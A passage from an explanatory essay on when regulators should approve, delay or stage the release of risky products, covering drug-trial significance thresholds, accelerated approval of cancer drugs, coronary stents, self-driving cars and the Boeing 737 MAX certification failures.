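This is positive when τ exceeds C/R. With a $50 million trial and an approval worth $1 billion, C/R is 5 percent. At the usual 2.5 percent threshold, the company would lose $25 million on average by testing an inert drug. At the 27.9 percent threshold for pancreatic cancer, it would gain $229 million on average.

Companies would have plenty of inert drugs to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every one they take into Phase 3. If even a few of those abandoned candidates entered trials, the assumption that half of all candidates work would no longer hold.

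Bates and colleagues also turn the argument around to limit the share of approved drugs that are inert. A company that wants to make money runs a trial only if it thinks the chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that the drug is inert and gets approved is at most τ. So, if companies judge their chances correctly, the inert share of approved drugs is at most

τ ÷ (C/R) = τR/C

The regulator can set a threshold for approval without knowing what the company believes about its drug, because it can infer enough from the company's willingness to pay for the trial. Bates and colleagues suggest a significance threshold of about C/(4R), where C is the cost of the trial and R is the value of approval. This keeps the share of approved drugs that are inert below 25 percent. For a $50 million trial, the threshold is 1.25 percent if approval is worth $1 billion and 0.125 percent if it is worth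 $10 billion.

The table shows the average profit from testing an inert drug when the trials cost $50 million in total. The first two profit columns come from Bates and colleagues, and the last applies the same calculation to the usual threshold for one trial.

| Value of approval | Must pass two trials (0.0625%) | Must pass one demanding trial (0.5%) | Must pass one ordinary trial (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
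| $1 billion | −$49 million | −$45 million | −$25 million |
| $10 billion | −$44 million | $0 | +$200 million |
| $100 billion | +$13 million | +$450 million | +$2,450 million |

Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial standard is stricter than necessary for typical drugs and too lax for the most profitable ones. The FDA has since made one trial the default, though reviewers can still ask for more convincing evidence than the minimum. This change makes the last column more relevant.

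The figures overstate the danger because they assume that an inert drug earns as much as a working one. Insurers may refuse to pay for an inert drug, and patients may sue. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, therefore cap its earnings at $800 million. For a drug that would earn $25 billion if it worked, tested in one demanding trial at a cost of $200 million, the cap lowers the upper limit on the inert share from 63 percent to 39 percent, or to 23 percent if the company strongly dislikes risk.

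Shi and colleagues also connect incentives to the approval rule. In their analysis, a regulator who knows nothing about a company's private beliefs and wants to be sure that its approvals do more good than harm on average should choose a threshold that keeps the upper limit on the inert share at or below B/(B + L). Here B is the benefit of approving a good drug and L is the harm from a false approval. The 25 percent limit therefore suits a case where L is three times B.

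A loose threshold makes sense for a pancreatic cancer drug because patients have so little to lose, but it also encourages companies to submit drugs they don't believe in if approval is profitable enough. At a trial cost of $200 million and a value of $1 billion, C/4R is 5 percent, twice the usual threshold but far below 27.9 percent. Reducing the reward for an inert drug would allow a looser threshold. For example, insurers could pay the full price only after a second trial confirms that the drug works.

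### What people would use instead

Every figure for benefit or harm depends on what people would use if the product were unavailable. If patients already have a drug that gives them 900 of the 1,000 life-years a good product provides in the invented example, each new good product adds only 100. The 22 extra good products then add 2,200 life-years, and the strict rule is better if a harmful product takes away more than 275.

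The extra products may also be substitutes for each other. A patient with high blood pressure can take only a limited number of drugs, so the tenth good drug adds much less than the first. The harms overlap less, since each harmful product can injure its own group of users. The loose rule is therefore less attractive when the extra products all treat the same condition, and more attractive when they treat conditions that previously had no treatment.

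Delaying a risky product can cause more deaths than it prevents if the product would replace something more dangerous. Nuclear power can cause serious accidents, but coal kills far more people for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. A hypothetical new reactor might cause two deaths on average over its lifetime. Five more years of safety review would reduce that to one, but a coal plant that kills 20 people a year would stay open in the meantime. The review would prevent one death and allow 100. If the reactor were going to replace wind turbines, which kill very few people, the same delay would cause almost no deaths, so a regulator needs to know what the reactor would replace to judge whether the review would save lives overall.

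### Who is harmed, and whether they agreed

Adding up benefits and harms treats a year of life as equally valuable whoever gains or loses it. With most medicines, the person who takes the risk also stands to benefit and can refuse, but part of the harm from other products falls on people who neither chose nor used them. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian, and careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. If hackers use an AI model to shut down a hospital, they harm patients who may never have used the model.

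Harm to third parties is a stronger reason for regulation than harm to users, even if a lost life counts the same in both cases. Well-informed buyers will avoid a product that is likely to hurt them, which limits the damage, but they have much less reason to avoid one that hurts strangers. For example, better labels can help a patient avoid a risky painkiller, but they do little to protect pedestrians from a dangerous car that someone else buys.

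Suppose a product gives a million users an average of 0.01 extra life-years each and kills 200 bystanders who would have lived another 40 years. The users gain 10,000 life-years and the bystanders lose 8,000, so the total favours approval. Economists sometimes defend such results by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but nobody can compensate the 200 people who died.

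A better defence applies if everybody is about as likely to use the product as to be a bystander. Each person then has reason to accept it before anyone knows who will die, as most people accept road traffic. The defence fails if the same people always bear the risk, as when a factory pollutes its neighbourhood but its customers live elsewhere.

Even users can consent only to risks they know about. A patient can't agree to a risk that nobody has found or that the company has hidden. So consent is a good reason to let dying patients try a drug with known dangers, but not a good reason to stop looking for unknown ones.

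### Rare catastrophes

One product kills 100 people every year. Another has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but many people would consider the second worse.

A regulator could account for this attitude by raising the number of deaths to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.2, a product that kills 100 people every year counts as about 251 deaths, and one with a 1 percent chance each year of killing 10,000 counts as about 631, or two and a half times as bad. But the regulator would also prefer a product that kills 200 people every year, which counts as about 577, to the second product, even though it kills twice as many people on average.

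Giving large accidents extra weight seems hard to justify if the only reason is that they are more shocking. There are better reasons to treat catastrophes differently. An accident with 10,000 victims can overwhelm hospitals and cause deaths that the estimate missed. People have a chance to notice and fix a problem that causes deaths steadily, but a rare catastrophe may come without warning. An estimated 1 percent chance of catastrophe is also likely to be much less reliable than a count of deaths that occur every year. A regulator can include all of this in the expected harm without giving large accidents extra weight. Waiting for more evidence can also be worth more when a mistake is impossible to undo.

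### Can lives be added up?

Whether we count lives or life-years can decide which rule is better. Suppose each of the 22 extra good products gives 100 elderly people another ten years, and each of the eight harmful products kills 40 children who would have lived another 70. Counted in life-years, the loose rule gains 22,000 and loses 22,400, so the strict rule is slightly better. Counted in lives, the loose rule saves 2,200 and loses 320, so it is much better. A reason to count life-years is that a child who dies loses more than an 80-year-old does, and a reason to count lives is that both have an equal right to protection.

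A deeper objection to adding up benefits and harms is that no one experiences the total. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that drug approval can mean weighing small benefits for many patients against devastating harm to a few. A headache pill might, for example, give 100 million people slight relief and kill five of them. If slight relief has any positive value, the total relief will outweigh five deaths once there are enough users. Yet no single user gains anything comparable to what each of the five loses, and it can seem wrong to let them die to relieve other people's headaches.

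But before anyone takes the pill, each user faces a 1 in 20 million risk of death. People routinely accept larger risks for smaller benefits, for instance by driving across town to a restaurant they like. If each user would sensibly choose the pill, a ban doesn't protect anyone from a choice they would regret. The objection is much stronger if all five deaths come from a group that doctors could identify, such as people with a certain gene. Those people face a far higher risk than the average user, and the regulator should make the company test for the gene or warn people who have it.

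### The case for a fixed safety minimum

A regulator could refuse any product above a certain level of danger, whatever its benefits. The best argument for this is that the people who estimate benefits often have reason to exaggerate them. A company that wants to sell a product with a 3 percent risk of serious harm can usually find an optimistic forecast of benefits large enough to justify the risk. A limit of 1 percent is harder to argue with. A clear limit would also make approval more predictable, which would encourage companies to develop products that can meet it.

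Fairness also matters when the harm falls on bystanders. People who live near a chemical plant can reasonably say that nobody may expose them to more than a certain level of risk, however much the plant's customers gain.

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it ignores what happens to people who go without the product. A cancer drug that kills 2 percent of its patients and cures half of them would fail a 1 percent limit, even if everyone with that cancer would otherwise die. The rotavirus vaccine Rotashield was too risky for American children but probably worth using in poorer countries, so no single limit could have been right in both places.

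A limit also counts only the harm from approving products. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA already worries too much about harm it causes by acting and too little about harm it causes by failing to act. A fixed limit would make this imbalance permanent. The people harmed by inaction are hard to identify, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary on Montazerhodjat and Lo's paper, describes them as lying in an "invisible graveyard".

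The reply seems right for patients who understand a risk and choose to take it, and regulators should compare the drug with those patients' alternatives. A minimum safety standard is easier to defend when the risk falls on bystanders, who cannot refuse it and may gain nothing from it. But even that standard should account for what the product replaces, because a limit that blocks a nuclear reactor could leave neighbours breathing smoke from the coal plant the reactor would have replaced.

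## Whether to wait for more evidence or release and learn

The rule for approving a single product assumes that the regulator must decide today. Often the regulator can wait for more evidence, and that can change the best decision.

Suppose a product has a 90 percent chance of being good, with a benefit of 100, and a 10 percent chance of being bad, with a harm of 500. The 10 percent risk is below the rule's cut-off of 100 ÷ 600, or 16.7 percent, so the regulator should release the product. The average gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Now suppose a year-long test would reveal whether the product is good, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a good one to 90. The regulator would then release it only if it was good, and the average gain would be 0.9 × 90 = 81, about twice as much.

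### The option value of waiting

The test prevents an average loss of 50 (a tenth of 500), and the delay costs an average of 9. The difference of 41 is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known.

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered land whose value as wilderness was uncertain. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build on it next year, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. An owner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving, and forgets that people will know more later, will therefore build too readily. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

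Waiting has this extra value only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, as the OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If the year's test revealed nothing, for example, waiting would simply reduce the average gain from 40 to 31. And if monitoring could limit the cost of a bad product to 20, releasing now would gain 88, which beats the 81 from waiting. The two choices are equal when

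90 − 0.1 × L = 81

so the break-even cost of a bad product, L, is 90.

Whether a bad product does more than 90 worth of harm depends largely on how quickly the problem is detected. Suppose it does 20 worth of harm a month. A regulator that could withdraw it within four and a half months should release now. One that would take a year should wait, because the harm would reach 240. Releasing early also depends on withdrawal ending the harm. A patient can stop taking a painkiller, but a faulty implant stays in the body after the maker stops selling it.

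Tests before release may miss the problem too. If the year's test caught only half of all bad products, the gain from waiting would be 56 when a bad product costs 500, and the break-even cost of a bad product would double to 180. If the fault appeared only in ordinary use, the regulator would give up a year of benefits without learning anything.

The harm from delay can also be irreversible. A patient who dies during the year of testing cannot benefit from the drug afterwards, so the fall from 100 to 90 has to include such deaths.

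### What European doctors learned about stents

A coronary stent is a metal mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied stents to measure how much doctors learn before and after a product goes on sale. They used monthly price and sales data from 788 hospitals in the United States and five European countries between 2004 and 2013.

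In Europe, a company could sell a stent once a private certifier was satisfied that it was safe and performed as intended. In the United States, the company usually also had to prove in a large randomised trial that the stent was effective.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of those trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |
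| Stents on the market at one time (average) | 11 | 39 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later on average, or 17 months later for the more advanced, drug-coated kind.

Many stents were on sale in Europe while their makers ran American trials, and European doctors could follow the results at conferences. Other stents had no American trial, so doctors could learn about them only from use. Grennan and Town compared the two groups.

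They inferred what doctors believed from what doctors used. If doctors are learning about a stent, its use should become less volatile as evidence accumulates, and cautious doctors should use it more as their doubts fade. Over two years, volatility fell by more than half for the stents in American trials and by about 15 percent for the others. Average use, relative to the number of patients who received no stent, rose about 2.7-fold for the stents in American trials and by about half for the others. Both differences between the groups are suggestive, but either could be due to chance.

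Grennan and Town then fitted a model of how doctors choose stents, which gave a clearer answer. In the model, a doctor's uncertainty about a stent's quality after t months of an American trial is roughly

σ = 1 / √(29 + 1.6t)

The 29 represents what doctors know about stents in general and what they learn from the European tests. Each month of an American trial adds 1.6. Uncertainty falls from 0.19 to 0.16 in the first six months, but only from 0.12 to 0.11 between months 24 and 30. A month of ordinary use is estimated to add nothing, though the margin of error includes gains of up to about a quarter of those from a month of trial.

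The CoStar stent did well in small early studies, but a full trial found it less effective than existing stents. Doctors who used it had apparently not noticed the difference before the trial. Once the result was known, its share of the European market collapsed.

The likely reason is that nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened afterwards. So these results show that doctors learn very little from use if nobody collects the evidence, not that they cannot learn from it.

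### The best length of trial for a stent

Longer trials give doctors more confidence, but they delay the stent and cost about $1.6 million a month. Grennan and Town estimated that the best trials would last 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required, which would increase the total value to patients and companies by 4 to 6 percent. The American delay was close to the best length, given the margin of error. Europe's own best increase is smaller, at 6 to 13 months, because it already benefits from American results.

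Testing also created some of the demand for stents. If companies had done no testing, doctors would have given them to about 12 percent of the patients they examined, instead of 24 percent with the European tests alone. Peltzman looked for this gain in trust after 1962 and did not find it.

If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the best policy would be to require no trials beyond the European ones, and total value would rise by 15 to 18 percent. This assumption is optimistic, because patients in ordinary use are not assigned to stents at random and keeping good records costs money.

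The 16-month estimate should not be applied to other products. If trials cost five times as much, the best extra length could be zero, and if new stents differed half as much in quality, it would be five months at most. Europe also checked stents for basic safety, so the comparison does not show what would happen if safety tests were dropped. Grennan and Town also treated the set of stents companies had invented as fixed. Longer trials would discourage companies from starting some projects, which was probably the main loss from the 1962 amendments, so the best length is likely to be shorter than their estimate.

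### The bargain behind accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better on them. Under accelerated approval, the company must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must also run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. More than 80 percent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020 were for cancer drugs.

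Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that the FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, although only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials; 22 percent had left the market, and 15 percent still had trials running.

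The FDA often converted an accelerated approval to a regular one based on another surrogate. Of the 48 conversions Liu and Kesselheim examined in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, 19 rested on longer survival and 21 on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died. The FDA converted one even though the confirmatory trial had failed. Some of the unproven drugs may still prolong life. Patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides a difference in survival.

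Over the period that Liu studied, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. But *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which covers withdrawals up to August 2025, reports that withdrawal took an average of 5.0 years for the 23 drugs that the FDA had approved on trials without a comparison group. The slowest took 10.1 years. Of 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed the deadline for their trials. Even 3.6 years is longer than the invented example allows, since a bad product there would have done all its damage in just over two years.

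### What patients gained from earlier access

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much early access benefited patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and older. About 179,000 of them received cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. For each drug with a proven survival benefit, Naci and colleagues applied the survival difference from the clinical trials to the patients who had received the drug early.

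The total gain was about 76,000 life-years, an average of five months for each patient who received any of the drugs, but most patients gained much less. About 55 percent received drugs with no proven survival benefit, and 17 percent received drugs for uses that later lost approval. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain.

Early approval can still be worthwhile when the results are this uneven. If nobody could have picked the three best drugs in advance, the FDA had to approve many disappointing ones to get those three to patients early. But it could have taken the disappointing ones off the market sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that confirmatory trials finished sooner for drugs with larger benefits, so the least useful drugs tended to stay unconfirmed the longest.

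Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on the early access, or about $263,000 per life-year. At the $100,000 per life-year that Philipson and colleagues assumed, the life-years gained were worth $7.6 billion, far less than Medicare spent. At $300,000, they were worth $22.8 billion, slightly more than it spent. This comparison overstates the cost to society, because part of the spending was profit for the drug companies. It may also overstate the benefit, because it counts only the drugs that prolonged life and subtracts nothing for any that shortened it.

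### The rules in 2026

A company whose drug is already on sale has less reason to finish a trial that might end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join the trial if they can get the drug without risking being put in the comparison group. In late 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA require confirmatory trials to be under way before approval, as AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* explains.

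The FDA "generally intends" to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval, according to its January 2025 draft guidance (Gibson Dunn, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval*, 2025). In some cases the agency may want every patient enrolled before it approves the drug, though it may make exceptions for rare diseases, as the law firm Akin Gump notes. RAPS's *Accelerated approval* adds that the FDA will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible.

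*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials that began before approval finished sooner. This is only a correlation, since companies may start early when they are confident in the drug. But the requirement to start trials before approval probably helps, because it removes an obvious opportunity to stall.

Confirmatory trials can reveal safety problems as well as a lack of benefit. The FDA approved the cancer drug Tazverik for two uses in 2020. The drug lost both approvals in June 2026 after a safety problem appeared in its confirmatory trial, according to IntuitionLabs, a supplier to the drug industry.

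The standard for ordinary approval is less settled than the announcement of a one-trial default suggested. In June 2026 the FDA published a revised draft that would let more companies rely on one trial backed by other evidence, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*. But Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* notes that the draft does not explicitly make one trial the default. If more drugs reach patients after a single trial, what doctors learn after approval will matter more.

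### The case for releasing imperfect self-driving cars

Driving software improves with experience on real roads, so delaying the release of self-driving cars could also delay safety improvements. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves argued for early release on these grounds. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

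Kalra and Groves compared the policies across 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved and how much people drove. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

In one scenario in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They become 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect first, they go on sale in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

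Most of that gap of 520,000 lives depends on assuming that wide use makes the cars improve faster and that an early start gets most people using them sooner. Very little of it comes from the first cars being slightly safer than human drivers. With 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that did 5 percent of the driving would save about 185 lives a year if they were 10 percent safer, and nearly 1,700 if they were 90 percent safer.

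### How the argument compares with the safety record

Waymo's record by mid-2026 is evidence against the idea that self-driving cars need wide use to become very safe. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Both figures are far closer to the stricter standards than to 10 percent. Yet at its recent pace, Waymo was driving only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

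The record does not support keeping such cars off the road until they are proven nearly perfect, though. Waymo gathered much of the evidence while carrying passengers, so a regulator that demanded proof first would have kept the company from getting it. But Waymo chose its cities and ran its own fleet, and a car that a less careful company sold to drivers everywhere could do much worse.

It is harder to tell whether Waymo's cars improved with use, as assumed in the model. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

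The 10 percent standard would also be hard to verify before release. By Kalra and Paddock's method, proving a 10 percent reduction in injuries would take roughly 700 million miles of driving. A regulator would therefore have to allow the cars on the road without knowing whether they met the standard. If they were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers and did 5 percent of the driving, they would cause about 185 extra deaths a year until somebody noticed. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for checking when a car was safe enough.

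She also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding, so in this case the backlash finished one company and spared the industry. (Kalra's spouse co-founded a self-driving company, Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the report.)

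The evidence supports early release on a small scale much better than it supports selling slightly safer cars to everybody.

### When to release in stages

In a staged release, a small group gets the product first, and the company or regulator widens access as evidence accumulates. AI companies do something similar when they give a new model to selected customers first. Arrow and Fisher considered a basic choice between developing now and waiting, but *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible.

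Suppose that no test can reveal whether the invented product is bad, but that a year's use by 5 percent of customers can. If the product is good, those customers get the full benefit and the rest get it a year late, for a total of 5 + 0.95 × 90 = 90.5. If it is bad, it does 5 percent of the damage, or 25. The average gain is

0.9 × 90.5 − 0.1 × 25 = 79

A staged release is nearly as good as a perfect test and almost twice as good as a full release. But if monitoring would limit the loss from a full release to 20, the regulator should skip the stages, because a full release would then gain 88.

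The rule of three gives a way to choose the size of each stage. If n people have used the product without harm, the risk is probably no higher than 3/n. Letting in ten times as many people would then harm at most about

10n × 3/n = 30

of them, whatever n is. So a company could go from 1,000 users to 10,000, then 100,000, then a million, and expect no more than about 30 victims at each step. If it went straight from 1,000 to a million, it could harm 3,000. This works only if each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear and somebody is recording it. The European stent market failed on records, and a harm that takes ten years to develop would pass through every stage unnoticed.

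The first users should also resemble the later ones in whatever affects the risk. A company with a fleet of cars in Phoenix can learn how the software handles heat and heavy traffic, but almost nothing about how it handles icy roads. It should treat the first snowy city as a new first stage, however many miles the cars have already driven.

Before the first stage begins, the regulator should decide which results would widen access, which would end it and when the evidence is due. Accelerated approval shows how hard these decisions are to make later, when a company has sales to protect and patients rely on the drug. A useful safeguard is to make access expire unless the company produces the evidence on time, so that the company doesn't benefit from delay.

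Releasing a product in stages offers little protection when the harm can spread beyond the first users. A company might release a genetically modified insect in a single valley, but the insects could breed and spread to the next valley before anyone had measured the effects.

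## How blame, deadlines and competition affect release decisions

The rules for when to approve, wait or release in stages assume that the decision-maker wants the best overall result. But officials can be blamed for their mistakes, and companies have rivals. These pressures can make decisions too strict or too lax.

### Visible and invisible victims

It is easier to blame a regulator for approving a drug that kills 100 people than for keeping out one that would have saved 100. When a drug kills people, journalists can find their families and Congress can summon the officials who approved it. Patients who die because a drug was kept out die of a disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of the dead it would have saved.

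The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the FEE commentary about the "invisible graveyard", argues that the FDA therefore has an incentive to delay new drugs. In the invented example, a good product gains 1,000 life-years and a harmful one loses 2,750, so under the approval rule the regulator should approve if the chance of harm is below 26.7 percent. Suppose officials take all the blame for a harmful product but get only a tenth of the credit for a good one. They will act as if the benefit were 100 life-years, and their cut-off will fall to 100 ÷ 2,850, or 3.5 percent. They will reject a product with a 10 percent chance of being harmful, although approving it would gain 625 life-years on average.

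Tabarrok adds that regulators tend to discover and correct false approvals, because doctors and researchers keep studying a drug once it is on sale. A rejected drug usually disappears, so if it worked, nobody finds out. This difference is real but smaller than it sounds. The correction can come too late for many patients, as it did with Vioxx, and a company can run another trial of a rejected drug or sell it in a country that has approved it.

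He would prefer that the FDA publish its verdicts and let patients and doctors decide. He points out that doctors already prescribe approved drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, and thinks they do it fairly well. But those drugs have passed safety trials for some other use, and a drug that no regulator had reviewed would not have.

### How the FDA protects its reputation

In *Reputation and Power*, Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, argues that officials fear damage to the agency's reputation for competence and vigilance, which he considers the main source of its influence. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that this reputation depends on several audiences, including Congress, the courts, the media, drug companies and patients.

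Approving a dangerous drug damages the FDA's reputation with nearly all of its audiences, so Carpenter's theory, like Tabarrok's, predicts caution. But it also predicts that the FDA will move faster when the people waiting for a drug can make themselves heard. In a statistical study of review times, Carpenter found shorter reviews for diseases that got more media coverage and for those whose richest patient organisation had more money. He told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that "better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results". Changes in the party or ideology of Congress and the president made no apparent difference to review times.

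A disease may attract money and coverage because it is deadly, which would be a good reason to hurry. Carpenter allowed for many clinical differences between drugs, but he may have missed some. If he is right, the victims of delay are sometimes visible. AIDS patients in the 1980s knew they were dying and knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and in 1988 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand them. People who will have a stroke in five years cannot organise like this because they do not know they will have one.

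The theory also suggests that large companies might get faster approvals without regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) makes this argument by modelling a regulator that keeps learning about a product while political pressure to approve it rises and falls. The regulator should approve the product once the disadvantages of further delay outweigh the value of learning more. A large company could reach that point sooner because the agency knows it from earlier applications, or because it chooses to treat diseases with well-organised patients. The faster approvals that critics often cite as evidence of capture are therefore weak evidence, though they don't rule it out.

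### Pressures to approve too soon

Review deadlines push the FDA to hurry because it cares about its reputation. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the FDA fears criticism for missing a deadline more than losing money. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups press it for a decision. These pressures could explain why Carpenter found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. He recommends that Congress pay for more reviewers instead of relying so heavily on deadlines.

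Fees from drug companies pay for many of the FDA's current reviewers. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it cannot use the fee to buy a favourable decision. The industry as a whole is more likely to have influence, because the FDA needs Congress to renew the fees every few years and companies help negotiate the terms. If the FDA had angered most of them, it might struggle to get good terms.

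The FDA also depends on companies for evidence, because they run the trials and submit the results. Reviewers can spot a weak study much more easily than a worrying result that a company never submitted.

Competition gives companies a reason to skip tests that would otherwise be worth their cost. Suppose two companies are about to launch similar products. A six-month test would cost each company $20 million and save it $50 million on average by finding faults before customers do. If only one company tests, it loses $100 million in sales to the other, which launches six months earlier. The table shows one company's gain or loss, compared with neither company testing.

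| | Rival tests | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | +$30 million | −$70 million |
| Company launches at once | +$100 million | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by launching at once. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip the test and both end up $30 million worse off than if both had done it. A rule that required the test would make both companies better off, as well as their customers. (Competition between AI developers may create a similar problem.)

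### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its small airliner with engines that used up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been planning an entirely new plane. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737, a design from the 1960s. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

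The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

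Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. The discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. They warned in meeting minutes that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

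A Boeing employee who was acting for the FAA agreed to this plan. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff carry out many certification tasks on its behalf, since they know the plane best and the agency has too few engineers to check everything. But Boeing still employed the staff who did this work for its planes, and in a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

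In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the result, but the House investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to report it.

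In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds without repeating its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The agency certified the plane in March 2017 and required only about two hours of computer-based training for pilots who already flew the previous 737.

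On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted the software more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had nearly crashed the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record that step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

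In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and MCAS forced the plane into a dive that killed all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

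### More testing or more independence?

More hours of ordinary test flying would probably not have revealed the fault. Before the first crash, airlines had been flying the plane for 17 months and Boeing had delivered at least about 200, so a few test planes were very unlikely to have the same sensor failure by chance. A deliberate test would have been far cheaper. Engineers could have fed the redesigned software a false reading in a simulator, with all the alarms that a bad sensor sets off, and watched how ordinary airline pilots coped.

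| What went wrong | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not tell the FAA about the 2012 simulator result | A duty to report dangerous results |
| Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign | Another test, aimed at the new design |
| The FAA approved the manual without knowing about the redesign | Reviewers who saw every major change |
| The FAA left the plane in service after the first crash | A regulator more willing to act on its own estimate |

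The main failure was that Boeing employees who knew about the danger did not tell the FAA. Independent reviewers with full access to Boeing's results would probably have asked for the missing test. It was easier for investigators to pick out the important warnings from 600,000 pages of records after two crashes. But the simulator result was in at least six internal Boeing documents, so it was not an obscure remark that became important only after the crashes.

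Independence alone would not have been enough. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA began its own detailed review of MCAS and concluded in a draft that the plane had complied with the rules.

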